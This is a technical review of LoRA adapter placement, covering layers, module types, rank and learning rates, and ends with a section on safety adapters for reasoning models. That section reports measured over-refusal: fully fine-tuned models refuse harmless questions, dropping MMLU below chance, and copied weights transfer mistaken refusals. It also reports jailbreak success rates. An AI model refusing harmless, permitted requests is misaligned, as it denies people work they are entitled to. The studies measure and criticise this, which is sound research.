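*Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) found a similar difference in preference training. Training only the bottom layer of Llama-3.1-8B gave a win rate of 24.8% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, compared with 8.2% for training only the top layer. Using three layers instead of one raised the win rate only to 25.3% at the bottom and 10.4% at the top.

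A likely reason is that a change in an early layer affects the input to every later layer. The model can then apply all its existing abilities to the changed input. A change in the last layer can only alter how the nearly finished result is converted into token scores. Full SFT may still move the top layers farthest, since it can change every layer at once.

But if one group of weights can learn the behaviour, that doesn't show that ordinary training used that group, since several groups may be able to learn it, as Li's experiment with frozen layers suggests. Failure doesn't rule a group out either, because the group may have had too few parameters or an unsuitable learning rate.

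### Learning which deltas to keep

In *Understanding Layer Significance in LLM Alignment*, Shi, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to rank every matrix in one procedure. They call each matrix a "layer", so Llama 2 7B has 225 of them, seven in each of its 32 transformer layers plus the output vocabulary matrix.

They first trained LoRA adapters until the loss had stabilized. They then froze the model and the adapters and gave each matrix i a score s_i, which controls how much of its delta remains:

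W_i = W_i,before + σ(s_i) · ΔW_i

The logistic function σ keeps the multiplier between 0 and 1. Gradient descent adjusted only the scores to minimize the loss on the training data, which took 11 minutes. The slope of the loss L with respect to a score is

∂L/∂s_i = σ(s_i) · (1 − σ(s_i)) · Σ_jk G_i,jk · ΔW_i,jk

where G_i is the gradient of the loss for matrix i. A score therefore rises when strengthening that matrix's delta would lower the loss. The highest-scoring 75% of the matrices count as important.

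This resembles an undo test on all matrices at once, but it only measures the effect of small adjustments to the deltas. The starting scores that Shi and colleagues tried (4, 2 and 1) keep 98%, 88% and 73% of each delta. A matrix's sensitivity to a small adjustment can differ from the effect of removing its whole delta, especially if other matrices can compensate. Their original formulation limits how many matrices can count as important, but the version they solve does not. The 75% cutoff is arbitrary.

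The sets of important matrices were very similar across three instruction datasets, with an overlap (matrices in both sets divided by matrices in either) of 0.89–0.93. Random sets of this size would overlap by about 0.60, so comparing the smaller sets of unimportant matrices is more informative. When the important sets overlap by 0.90, about 47 of the 56 matrices to freeze are the same for both datasets, compared with 14 by chance. Runs on the same data with different random seeds overlapped by 0.91–0.92, so changing the dataset made hardly more difference than changing the seed. Between Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, the overlap was only 0.70.

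Shi and colleagues then froze the lowest-scoring quarter and retrained. For Llama 2 7B with LoRA, the score on MT-Bench, a conversation test that GPT-4o graded out of 10, rose from 4.02 to 4.33. In a second comparison with the same model and data, it rose from 3.98 to 4.15. Freezing random matrices instead gave scores of 3.89 and 3.96, freezing the first ones gave 3.71, and freezing the last ones gave 3.99.

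The two results for the same method, 4.33 and 4.15, differ by as much as the gain in the second comparison, so the evidence that freezing improves the model is weak. There is stronger evidence that many matrices can stay frozen without much harm. On Mistral 7B, training only the top 30% of matrices scored 4.75, compared with 4.68 for training all of them, though training only the top 10% scored 4.39.

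### Later attempts to choose layers

More recent work casts doubt on a single ranking for all tasks. When Zuo and colleagues picked the seven most important of 24 layers for each of their four datasets, the average overlap between datasets was 0.395, compared with about 0.17 for random choices. The English and Chinese instruction sets shared six layers, but three of the six pairs of datasets shared only the model's first three layers. Shi's datasets all contained general instructions, which may be why their rankings agreed well.

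Zuo and colleagues also turned their analysis into a method for choosing layers before training. They set each attention and MLP output of the base model to zero in turn, added up the effects for each layer, and placed adapters in the layers with the largest totals. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, rank-16 adapters in eight of 28 layers averaged 59.1% on eight commonsense tests, compared with 56.9% for adapters in all layers. The advantage disappeared in single-seed tests of larger models. Qwen3-8B scored the same either way, and Qwen3-32B scored 0.2 points lower with the selected layers.

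Another experiment measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. With adapters in only 12 of the 36 layers, perplexity was 12.3 for the selected layers, 14.1 for the first 12, 15.0 for the last 12 and 16.4 for random layers. With adapters in all 36 layers, it was 5.75, so even the best set of 12 made the model much worse at predicting the text.

The zeroing step measures how much the base model depends on a layer, which may be a poor guide to which layers to train. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that models are very sensitive to deleting or swapping early and final layers but tolerate it well in the middle. Yet Zhao and colleagues got their best math results by training the middle layers, and the correlation Harada and colleagues found also peaks there. In Zuo's analysis of trained adapters, the first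 three layers ranked among the most important for every dataset, while Zhao's results are evidence against training the bottom fifth. Settling this disagreement would require training early and middle layers separately on the same model and data, with the same number of adapter parameters.

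## Which module types to adapt, and whether more rank can replace them

Early LoRA users mostly adapted only the q and v matrices. The usual advice now is to adapt every attention and MLP matrix, and most of the benefit seems to come from the MLP. For language models, raising the rank of attention adapters generally doesn't make up for leaving the MLP frozen.

### How q and v became the default

Hu and colleagues compared module types on GPT-3 with a fixed budget of about 18 million adapter parameters, enough for rank 8 on one attention matrix per layer, rank 4 on two, or rank 2 on all four. On WikiSQL, where the model turns English questions into database queries, adapting q and k gave 71.4% accuracy and adapting q and v gave 73.7%. Adapting all four also gave 73.7%, and did slightly better than q and v on MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another (91.7% against 91.3%).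 They still judged q and v the best choice overall and used that pair in most of their experiments.

The LoRA paper kept the MLP frozen throughout, for simplicity and to save parameters. The default of adapting only the query and value matrices therefore came from a comparison that included no MLP adapters.

They also varied the rank. These are the WikiSQL scores, which typically varied by about 0.5 points between random seeds:

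| Adapted matrices | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 4 | Rank 8 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q | 68.8 | 69.6 | 70.5 | 70.4 | 70.0 |
| q, v | 73.4 | 73.3 | 73.7 | 73.8 | 73.5 |
| q, k, v, o | 74.1 | 73.7 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 73.9 |

Adapting q alone at rank 64 uses 32 times as many parameters as adapting q and v at rank 1, but scores 3.4 points lower. Even within attention, more rank on one matrix did not replace an adapter on another.

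### Adapting all linear layers

*QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) reports that adapters on q and v alone did not match full fine-tuning of LLaMA 7B on Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 instructions with answers. The comparison measured how closely the model's text overlapped with reference answers. Matching full fine-tuning required adapters on all the linear layers. With those in place, ranks from 8 to 256 gave similar results.

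This doesn't rule out that a higher rank would have made up for adapting only q and v, because the finding about rank applies only to adapters on all layers. In this model, all-linear adapters also have 4.8 times as many parameters as q-and-v adapters of the same rank.

Alpaca may have been too small for rank to matter. All-linear adapters of rank 8 have about 20 million parameters in LLaMA 7B. If the answers average 100 tokens, the dataset contains about 5 million answer tokens. Thinking Machines estimates that memorizing typical training text takes roughly one bit per token, and cites work showing that networks can store about two bits per parameter. By these estimates, even rank 8 had several times the capacity needed.

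*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) did find an effect of rank. They trained Llama-2-7B on about 110,000 programming instructions and tested it on HumanEval, which asks for short Python functions. Scores rose as rank increased from 16 to 64 to 256. At each rank, attention-only adapters did worse than MLP-only or all-linear adapters, and most of the all-linear gain came from the MLP. They still recommended all-linear adapters, at rank 256 if memory allows. At equal rank, the MLP adapters in this model have about 1.4 times as many parameters as the attention adapters, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of module choice from that of adapter size.

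The scaling factor α/r may also help explain why the two groups disagree about rank. Dettmers and colleagues kept α fixed, so the factor shrank as rank grew, and relied on the learning rate to compensate. Biderman and colleagues set α = 2r, which keeps the factor at 2. At rank 256, they found that α = 512 worked much better than 32 or 256 at every learning rate they tried. But Thinking Machines used α = 32 at every rank, found no better value, and still matched full fine-tuning with high-rank adapters. Whether α should grow with rank is unsettled.

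### The Thinking Machines experiments

*LoRA Without Regret* tested these choices more systematically. Thinking Machines trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models for one epoch on the Tülu 3 instruction dataset and part of the OpenThoughts3 reasoning dataset. Ranks ranged from 1 to 512. The company tried a range of constant learning rates for each configuration and compared each configuration's best result. It measured supervised training by log loss, which is lower when the model assigns higher probability to the correct tokens. Log loss gives smoother comparisons than benchmark scores, but a lower loss doesn't guarantee better answers.

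On Llama-3.1-8B, attention-only adapters learned clearly less well than MLP-only adapters, and adding attention adapters to the MLP adapters gave no further benefit. Attention adapters of rank 256 (0.25 billion parameters) learned less well even than MLP adapters of rank 128 (0.24 billion), so the MLP adapters' advantage doesn't come from having more parameters.

The same ordering appeared on a small subset of OpenThoughts3 with rank-256 adapters and in RL on MATH, a set of competition problems. In both settings, MLP-only adapters performed about as well as adapters on the attention and MLP blocks together.

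The company ran other RL experiments to test how much rank is necessary. It trained Llama-3.1-8B with a reward for correct answers on MATH or on grade-school math problems. Rank-1 adapters reached the same peak performance as full fine-tuning, within the noise of RL. The company chose Llama because Qwen's pretraining data already improves that model's math performance, which makes it harder to tell what RL adds. It then trained Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepMath, a larger and harder dataset, with answers limited to 8,192 tokens. Low-rank adapters, high-rank adapters and full fine-tuning again learned at almost the same pace.

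### Adapters on experts

Thinking Machines also found that attention-only adapters did worse in Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model that uses eight of its 128 experts for each token. The company gave each expert its own adapter and divided the chosen rank by eight. At rank 32, for example, each expert's adapter has rank 4, so the ranks of the eight active experts add up to 32.

Equal rank is a poor measure of equal size in such a model. For rank setting r, the adapter parameters in one layer are:

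| Adapted matrices | Stored parameters | Parameters used for one token |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 17,408r | 17,408r |
| Experts | 135,168r | 8,448r |

These counts follow from the model's stream width of 2,048 and expert width of 768. The expert adapters store nearly eight times as many parameters as the attention adapters, but each token uses only half as many expert-adapter parameters as attention-adapter parameters. The company gives matched parameter counts only for Llama, so its mixture-of-experts result is weaker evidence that a given number of adapter parameters is more effective in the experts than in attention.

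Each expert also processes only one token in sixteen on average. On a small dataset, some expert adapters may receive very little training.

### Matching parameter counts

To compare placements fairly, one can fix the number of adapter parameters P and solve for the rank:

P = r · Σ (d_in + d_out)

The sum covers every adapted matrix in every layer. Using the cost per unit of rank given earlier for Llama-3.1-8B, the ranks that match MLP-only adapters of rank 128 are:

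| Adapted matrices | Parameters per unit of rank, all layers | Matching rank |
|---|---|---|
| q and v | 425,984 | 532 |
| All attention matrices | 851,968 | 266 |
| All MLP matrices | 1,769,472 | 128 |
| All-linear | 2,621,440 | 86 |

Thinking Machines' reported totals probably also include an adapter on the output vocabulary matrix. This adapter adds 4,096 + 128,256 = 132,352 parameters per unit of rank. Including it gives 0.252 billion parameters for attention at rank 256 and 0.243 billion for the MLP at rank 128, which match the reported figures after rounding. With or without it, the attention and MLP adapters differ in size by less than 4%, so the central comparison is fair.

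PEFT's *Method comparison* provides another test with nearly equal budgets. PEFT is Hugging Face's library for adapters and similar methods. One of its developers compared rank-32 adapters on q and v, the library's default in this test, with rank-10 adapters on the MLP:

| Adapted matrices | Rank | Parameters | Test accuracy | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q and v | 32 | 9.2M | 48.2% | 20.7 GB |
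| MLP | 10 | 9.5M | 51.3% | 23.0 GB |

Even rank-8 MLP adapters, with 18% fewer parameters than the q-and-v adapters, scored 50.3%. Rank-32 MLP adapters scored 54.8% but used over three times as many parameters as the q-and-v adapters. These results come from one developer's machine and leave out k and o, so they are weaker evidence about attention as a whole than the Thinking Machines comparison.

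The extra memory probably comes from stored inputs, because training an adapter on the down matrix requires keeping that matrix's wide input for every token until the gradients have been computed. Raising the rank of the MLP adapters barely changed memory use.

### Why each placement needs its own learning rate

A learning rate that suits attention-only adapters may be too high for all-linear ones. Early in training, Adam moves each entry of B by about the learning rate η. For a small step, the loss therefore falls by roughly

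η · Σ |∂L/∂B_ij|

where the sum covers all the adapted matrices. Adding MLP adapters adds terms to the sum, so the same η changes the model more. The best learning rate can therefore be lower, although the formula doesn't determine it.

A small study of Qwen3-8B, *Is Attention Enough?*, shows how much this can matter. Its author trained rank-8 adapters on 512 math examples at several learning rates and measured the loss on separate validation examples:

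| Learning rate | Attention-only loss | All-linear loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.363 | 0.356 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.364 | 0.374 |

All-linear wins at the lower rate and attention-only at the higher one. A comparison that used only one rate could have favored either placement.

Changing the rank within one placement requires less retuning. Thinking Machines found that, with the α/r factor, the best learning rate changed by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512. It was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, or perhaps fifteen times for runs shorter than about 100 steps. These figures help in choosing the range to search, but each placement still needs its own search. If the best result is at the edge of the range, the range should be extended before placements are compared.

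Batch size needs checking too. On a 10,000-example subset of OpenThoughts3, large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and increasing the rank did not close the gap.

### Do attention adapters add anything to MLP adapters?

The evidence for putting adapters on the MLP is stronger than the evidence for leaving attention out. Thinking Machines found that MLP-only and all-linear adapters performed roughly equally, but it interprets the *QLoRA* results as showing a further gain from adding attention. Biderman and colleagues found that the MLP accounted for most of the gain, so attention may still contribute a little.

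Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found little difference in their study of document memorization, *Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression*. They trained a separate rank-16 adapter for each document, using questions and answers generated from its text. The adapters used DoRA, a LoRA variant that trains the size and direction of the weights separately. The base models were Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the documents were 20 stories from NarrativeQA and 20 patient records from LongHealth.

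When the models had to answer questions without seeing the document, their answers overlapped with the reference answers as follows, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Adapted matrices | NarrativeQA | LongHealth |
|---|---|---|
| MLP only | 0.207 | 0.231 |
| All-linear | 0.208 | 0.221 |

The differences are small and point in opposite directions. Attention-only adapters scored 0.02 to 0.09 below MLP-only adapters across the two datasets. But at rank 16 in Llama-3.1-8B, attention-only adapters have about 14 million parameters, compared with 28 million for MLP-only and 42 million for all-linear adapters, so having fewer parameters could explain part of attention's lower scores.

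The near-tie between MLP-only and all-linear doesn't show that attention adapters are useless. All-linear has more parameters, so a tie could mean that the extra ones do little, or that the MLP adapters already had enough capacity for the task. Comparing the two with equal parameter budgets that are too small for the dataset would be more informative.

### Cases that favor other placements

*Is Attention Enough?* also compared attention-only and all-linear adapters in full training runs, using 25,348 math examples, three seeds and a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ for both. On 1,319 grade-school math problems, the original model scored 84.5%, while the adapted models averaged 90.6% with attention-only adapters and 90.1% with all-linear adapters. The author had decided in advance to treat any gap below one percentage point as inconclusive, which includes this 0.5-point difference.

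Attention-only adapters beat all-linear adapters with every seed, but only by five to seven problems. In one pair of runs, the attention-only model solved 54 problems that the all-linear model missed, and missed 47 that the all-linear model solved. The result mainly shows that a small attention adapter, here with 7.7 million parameters against 21.8 million for all-linear, can be enough when the model already does well. The all-linear runs also overfitted faster after the first epoch.

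Image classifiers seem to be a clearer exception. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, adapted CLIP image models to eight classification tasks with one adapter per task, then added all eight weight changes to a single model. Attention-only adapters gave the best merged model at every size.

The paper also reports each merged model's accuracy relative to the separate models. Dividing the accuracy by that ratio gives an estimate of how well the separate models did before merging:

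| Adapted matrices | Merged, ViT-B-32 | Merged, ViT-B-16 | Merged, ViT-L-14 | Separate, ViT-B-32 | Separate, ViT-B-16 | Separate, ViT-L-14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 74.0% | 76.3% | 87.1% | 87.8% | 90.8% | 93.2% |
| MLP only | 69.2% | 71.2% | 82.0% | 88.7% | 91.3% | 93.4% |
| All-linear | 73.0% | 75.2% | 85.4% | 89.2% | 91.9% | 93.9% |

The estimates give more weight to tasks that kept more of their performance after merging, so small differences are uncertain. But they suggest that attention-only adapters were no better at learning the individual tasks. Their advantage was that the eight changes interfered less with one another when merged.

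In image generation, the better placement can depend on the quality measure. *FoA-SR* (2026) trained rank-64 adapters for FLUX.2, an image model, to restore detail in low-resolution photographs. Adding adapters to the feed-forward (MLP) layers raised MUSIQ, an automatic rating of visual quality, from 66.1 to 69.5. It also lowered PSNR, which measures how closely the pixels match the original photograph, from 22.1 to 21.8. Adapting the extra attention projections that process the conditioning input improved both measures, MUSIQ to 67.4 and PSNR to 22.6. The broader placements also had more parameters, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of module type.

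Some models have important matrices outside attention and the MLP. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied π₀.₅, a robot-control model that refines its planned actions over several steps. Separate modules pass the current step to the network. The training software's default list of matrices to adapt left these modules out.

Rank-32 adapters on the timestep modules alone raised the success rate from 85.0% to 90.0% after 20 training steps, while adapters on attention and the MLP lowered it to 83.4%. After 100 steps, the timestep adapters reached 93.0% and the attention and MLP adapters reached 91.4%. The final gap is small, but the results show that adapting many modules can still leave out useful ones.

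### Why adapting the MLP might work better

Thinking Machines suggests that the MLP matters because it holds most of the parameters. For a small gradient step, the effect of training on token j on the model's prediction of token i depends on

K(i, j) = g_i · g_j

where each g is the gradient of the log-probability of the correct token. The dot product adds up contributions from every trainable weight, so the matrices with the most weights usually contribute most. The full set of these values is the empirical neural tangent kernel.

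LoRA approximately preserves each adapted matrix's contribution. At the start of training, B is zero and only B has a nonzero gradient. If G_i and G_j are the full gradients of an adapted matrix, and σ² is the variance of the random entries in A, the expected dot product of the two gradients for B is

(α²σ² / r) ⟨G_i, G_j⟩

where ⟨G_i, G_j⟩ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results. Each adapted matrix therefore contributes in proportion to what it would contribute in full fine-tuning, while a frozen matrix contributes nothing. Raising the rank of attention adapters makes their own contribution less noisy but cannot supply the missing MLP part. This would explain why more rank fails to replace MLP adapters.

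Thinking Machines offers this only as a possible explanation. Matrices with many weights need not dominate if their gradients are small, and Ruscio and Thompson found that gradients per parameter differ greatly even within attention. The argument also describes gradient descent over a short period, whereas real runs use Adam for many steps. A direct test would measure each matrix's contribution to K and check whether these contributions predict which placement learns fastest.

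Another explanation is that MLPs store facts and other learned associations. The document experiments fit this explanation. So does Ward and colleagues' finding that removing MLP adapters usually hurt a reasoning model more than removing attention adapters did. However, the MLP adapters had more parameters in both studies.

Limited storage capacity probably doesn't explain the gap in RL. Thinking Machines trained on about 10,000 MATH problems with 32 answers each. If the reward for each answer provides about one bit of information, the whole run provides about 320,000 bits. Even rank-1 attention adapters have about 852,000 parameters, yet attention-only adapters did worse than MLP-only ones.

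The weight changes from full fine-tuning are weak evidence that the MLP needs more adapter capacity. Biderman and colleagues continued pretraining Llama-2-7B on code and counted the directions needed to account for 90% of the squared change in each weight matrix. MLP matrices needed more directions than attention matrices, but random noise would produce the same pattern because of the matrices' shapes. It would need about 51% of the available directions in a square attention matrix and 71% in one of these MLP matrices. Biderman and colleagues also note that a low-rank solution may exist even when full fine-tuning finds a high-rank one.

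A difference in learning speed fits the evidence better. In *Is Attention Enough?*, all-linear adapters reached a lower loss than attention-only adapters after training on 512 examples, but the best losses were almost identical with the full dataset. This result comes from one model and one task, but it suggests that attention-only adapters can sometimes catch up with enough data.

### A default placement and when to change it

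All-linear adapters with uniform rank are a sensible default for language models. MLP-only adapters may do just as well, but adding attention increases the parameter count by only 48% at equal rank in Llama-3.1-8B, and covers tasks that require changes to attention. If the adapter has to be smaller, it is usually better to lower the rank everywhere than to drop the MLP. In the same model, rank 5 on all matrices has about as many parameters as rank 16 on attention alone.

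The rank should depend on the amount of training data. Hugging Face's guide for its TRL library suggests rank 256 for supervised training on typical post-training datasets and ranks 1 to 32 for RL. Rank 256 is a cautious choice for large datasets, and the *QLoRA* results suggest that much lower ranks can be enough for small ones. In the guide's RL test, rank-1 all-linear adapters on SmolLM3-3B matched the reward curve of full fine-tuning over 500 steps.

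Several situations justify testing another placement:

- **Very limited memory.** Attention-only adapters can need less memory during training even with the same number of parameters. They are worth trying if lowering the rank of all-linear adapters doesn't save enough.
- **Many adapters to store or serve.** If the base model already does well, a small attention adapter may be enough. MLP-only adapters are another option, and save about a third of the parameters of all-linear ones at equal rank in Llama-3.1-8B.
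- **Adapters that will be merged.** The CLIP results favor attention-only placement for combining several tasks in one model. The test should score the merged model, since the best separate adapters may not merge best.
- **Experts or unusual modules.** The user should print the names of the adapted matrices before training and check that they include the experts and any modules specific to the architecture.
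- **Abilities that must stay unchanged.** A safety adapter, for example, may need a narrower placement to preserve reasoning, even if all-linear adapters learn the safety data better.

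## Where to place a safety adapter when reasoning must be preserved

After a model is trained to reason at length, it often answers harmful requests that it used to refuse. Developers usually repair this with further training on refusals, which tends to lower the model's scores in mathematics, science and coding. Researchers call this loss the safety tax. Each placement of a safety adapter therefore needs both a safety score and a reasoning score, because a model that refused every request would get a perfect safety score.

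### Refusal training on three reasoning models

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, used three models that had learned to reason from the written solutions of DeepSeek-R1: Qwen models of 7B and 14B and a Llama model of 8B. Their procedure was:

1. Train the model by SFT on harmful requests, each answered with one sentence of thought and a refusal.
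2. Save a checkpoint after every epoch, for 5 epochs of full fine-tuning or 10 of LoRA.
3. Give each checkpoint the 310 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, and have another model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, judge whether each answer is safe.
4. Test reasoning on AIME 2024, GPQA and two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP, averaging over eight sampled answers per question.

Unless they were testing something else, the adapters had rank 1 and covered only the MLP.

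Full fine-tuning made all three models much safer but lowered their reasoning scores. LoRA made them about as safe and kept reasoning close to its starting level. With LoRA, the 14B model got slightly worse at coding and the 8B model got slightly worse on AIME, while the 7B model improved.

In the 14B model, the weight changes from full fine-tuning had a stable rank of about 40 to 100 in most layers. Stable rank is low when a few directions dominate. Random matrices of the same shapes would have a stable rank of roughly 490 to 2,000, so the weight changes were far more concentrated than noise, though well above rank 1. Rank-1 adapters taught refusal about as well, so the task needs a much lower rank than full fine-tuning used. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspect that the extra directions damage reasoning.

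The learning rate may also explain part of the difference. Every run used 5 × 10⁻⁵, but Thinking Machines found that LoRA works best at about ten times the rate that suits full fine-tuning. The shared rate was therefore probably more aggressive for full fine-tuning than for LoRA. Repeating the full fine-tuning runs at a lower rate would show how much of the safety tax comes from the learning rate.

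Some of the measured loss in reasoning is refusal, because the coding tests give a zero both to a model that declines a harmless problem and to one that can no longer solve it. The standard software for these tests starts each answer with a sentence introducing a Python script. Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed that sentence because it led the fully fine-tuned model to write code for problems it would otherwise often have refused.

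### Placement results on the 14B model

The placement tests used rank-1 adapters on the 14B model, which has 48 layers. Xue and Mirzasoleiman plotted each placement's ten checkpoints by safety and reasoning, then compared the placements' Pareto frontiers. A checkpoint is on the frontier if no other checkpoint of that placement beats it on one score without scoring worse on the other. The parameter counts below follow from the model's widths.

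| Adapted matrices | Layers | Parameters | Trade-off between safety and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and MLP | All | 4.3M | Similar to MLP only |
| MLP | All | 2.7M | Reference for the other all-layer placements |
| up | All | 0.9M | About equal to the full MLP, better on coding |
| gate | All | 0.9M | Worse than up |
| down | All | 0.9M | Clearly worse than up |
| up | 17–32 | 0.3M | Equal to up in all layers on AIME and GPQA, slightly worse on coding |
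| up | 5–20 | 0.3M | Worse than layers 17–32 |
| up | 25–40 | 0.3M | Worse than layers 17–32 |

The three single-matrix placements have the same number of parameters, so adapter size can't explain why up did best. The shared learning rate could explain part of down's poor result, because an adapter's change tends to be smaller when the matrix has a narrower output. But the learning rate can't explain why up beat gate, because those two matrices have the same shape.

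The MLP formula suggests another reason for down's weakness. A rank-1 adapter on down adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream for every token. A rank-1 adapter on up changes the hidden units before the gate scales them, so it can push different tokens in different directions, depending on which gates are open. An adapter on gate can do this too, so up's advantage over gate remains unexplained.

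Only layers 21–24 are unique to the middle range, because layers 17–20 are also in the early range and layers 25–32 are also in the late one. Those four layers may matter most, or refusal may need layers from both sides of them. The test also adapted only the up projection. Its result fits the mid-layer findings for SFT, but it doesn't show that layers 17–32 would be the best place for gate, down or attention adapters.

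All these comparisons rest on small differences on small tests. AIME has only 30 questions, and selecting a frontier from ten checkpoints using the same questions as the reported scores favors lucky checkpoints. The large reduction in adapter size is more convincing than the ranking, since an adapter with 0.3 million parameters in a 14-billion-parameter model did nearly as well as one nine times as large.

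### Attention on its own

Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested attention adapters only together with MLP adapters. The closest evidence on attention alone comes from *Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026), which copied weights from parts of RealSafe-R1-7B into the same 7B Qwen model. RealSafe is a version of that model that others had trained to refuse harmful requests. The paper used 100 harmful requests that RealSafe refuses but the original model answers, and apparently chose 100 harmless requests in the same way.

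| Matrices copied from RealSafe | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, all layers | 8 | 2 |
| MLP, all layers | 61 | 33 |
| Attention and MLP, first half of layers | 24 | 4 |
| Attention and MLP, second half of layers | 44 | 7 |

Because of this selection, the counts show how much of RealSafe's behavior each part carries over, not how often the models would refuse in ordinary use.

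Copying the MLP transfers far more refusals than copying attention, but the MLP has about seven times as many weights in this model, so the two blocks transfer a similar number of refusals per weight. Copying the MLP also transfers a third of RealSafe's mistaken refusals. Copying both blocks in the second half of the layers produces 17 fewer correct refusals than copying the MLP alone, but also 26 fewer mistaken ones, so choosing by layer may preserve usefulness better than choosing by module type.

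Zong and colleagues also copied the MLP matrices four layers at a time. Layers 8–11 of 28 transferred the most refusals, but only 13, compared with 11 for layers 20–23. At the same relative depth in a 48-layer model, layers 8–11 would be roughly layers 14–20, which are within Xue and Mirzasoleiman's early range but only partly within their middle range. In both studies, the best place was at neither end of the network, but the exact region differed.

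The effects of different blocks of layers on refusals were not additive. The best set of six MLP blocks produced 64 refusals, and adding the seventh reduced this to 61. Copied attention weights did poorly, but as in other tests that keep only part of a delta, this doesn't rule out that attention adapters could learn refusal if trained alone. Zong and colleagues measured refusals but not reasoning, so the effect of attention-only adapters on reasoning is unknown.

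### Why spare rank could damage reasoning

Xue and Mirzasoleiman use a simplified model to explain why rank 1 succeeds. In the model, a single matrix performs a base task (standing for reasoning) and then learns a second task (standing for safety). The two tasks use perpendicular sets of input directions.

The inputs for the safety task also contain a little noise in the directions that the base task uses. The correct safety output ignores this noise, but the matrix still responds to it, which causes a small error. Suppose that the safety task needs an update of rank r_s. An adapter of rank r_s learns the task and leaves the base task alone. An adapter with a higher rank r has r − r_s directions to spare, and training uses them to shrink the remaining error. The best way to do so is to cancel the strongest directions of the base task, since these respond most to the noise. The loss on the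 base task is then at most

C · (r − r_s) / s_base

plus a term that vanishes as the noise shrinks. C is the loss from forgetting the base task completely, and s_base is the stable rank of the matrix that performs it. When s_base is 118.5, one spare direction costs at most 0.8% of C. When it is 15.5, the same direction can cost 6.5%, and at 1.2 it can cost 83%. A complex base task is spread over many directions, so losing a few of them does little harm.

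An adapter whose rank r is too low can't fully learn the safety task. If the matrix for that task has stable rank s_safety and r is smaller than s_safety, the loss on the task can't fall below C · (1 − r/s_safety). LoRA should therefore work best when the new behavior is simple and the ability to be preserved is complex. Full fine-tuning has no limit on rank, so in this model it eventually cancels the whole base task.

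The theory describes training run to convergence, but real runs usually stop much earlier. Only weak noise pushes training toward cancelling the base task, so the effect may be small in a short run. Xue and Mirzasoleiman also assume that reasoning has a high stable rank because it is complex, but they didn't measure it. Their theory covers a single matrix, whereas rank-1 adapters on the MLP of the 14B model change 144 matrices. The theory gives a reason to avoid a needlessly high rank but doesn't predict which matrices or layers to adapt.

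### Models that were not trained to reason

The theory predicts that LoRA will work less well when the ability being preserved is simple. To test this, Xue and Mirzasoleiman gave the same kind of safety training to Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a model without long reasoning, and measured its usefulness on three short language-understanding tasks (COPA, MultiRC and CB). LoRA no longer gave a good trade-off between safety and usefulness, and they suggest this is because following instructions involves fewer directions than reasoning does. But this model is also much smaller than the other three, and the tests are different, so either could be the cause.

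Larger instruction-tuned models did not have the same problem. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 4,000 jailbreak prompts, harmful requests written to get around a model's safeguards. The table shows how often unseen jailbreaks from the WildJailbreak test succeeded, along with MT-Bench scores for conversation and MATH-500 scores for mathematics.

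| Model | Training | Successful jailbreaks | MT-Bench | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 40.1% | 7.65 | 71.2% |
| | SFT, full | 0.1% | 6.64 | 60.4% |
| | SFT, LoRA | 7.8% | 7.64 | 70.2% |
| | DPO, full | 16.0% | 7.64 | 66.4% |
| | DPO, LoRA | 29.4% | 7.71 | 71.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 18.3% | 7.43 | 45.8% |
| | SFT, full | 0.1% | 6.06 | 32.6% |
| | SFT, LoRA | 0.5% | 7.31 | 45.6% |
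| | DPO, full | 6.5% | 7.37 | 45.8% |
| | DPO, LoRA | 11.2% | 7.58 | 46.2% |

LoRA with SFT blocked most of the jailbreaks with little loss in mathematics or conversation. Conversational ability is close to the instruction-following ability that was thought to be fragile, so the 1.5B model's failure doesn't extend to instruction-tuned models in general. A third model, Mistral-7B, lost more, falling from 6.55 to 6.20 on MT-Bench.

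The effect of rank does not fit the theory well either. Mou and colleagues found that rank mattered only slightly, with very low ranks tending to reduce general ability more and very high ranks weakening the safety gain. From the excess-rank bound, we would expect high ranks to reduce general ability more.

With DPO, LoRA fully preserved mathematics and conversation but stopped fewer jailbreaks than it did with SFT. These runs compare LoRA with full training, so they can't show whether the same matrices or layers work best for DPO and SFT. Mou and colleagues left RL on reasoning models to future work. The placement advice from the 14B model therefore applies to SFT on refusals, and a developer who uses DPO or RL should test it again.

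The fully trained Llama model is another case where refusals can look like lost knowledge. After SFT, its score on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test, fell from 54.5% to 9.3%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Mou and colleagues read the answers and confirmed that the models often refused harmless questions. After full DPO, the MMLU score fell to 11.8%, while the mathematics score didn't change.

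### When low rank does not protect reasoning

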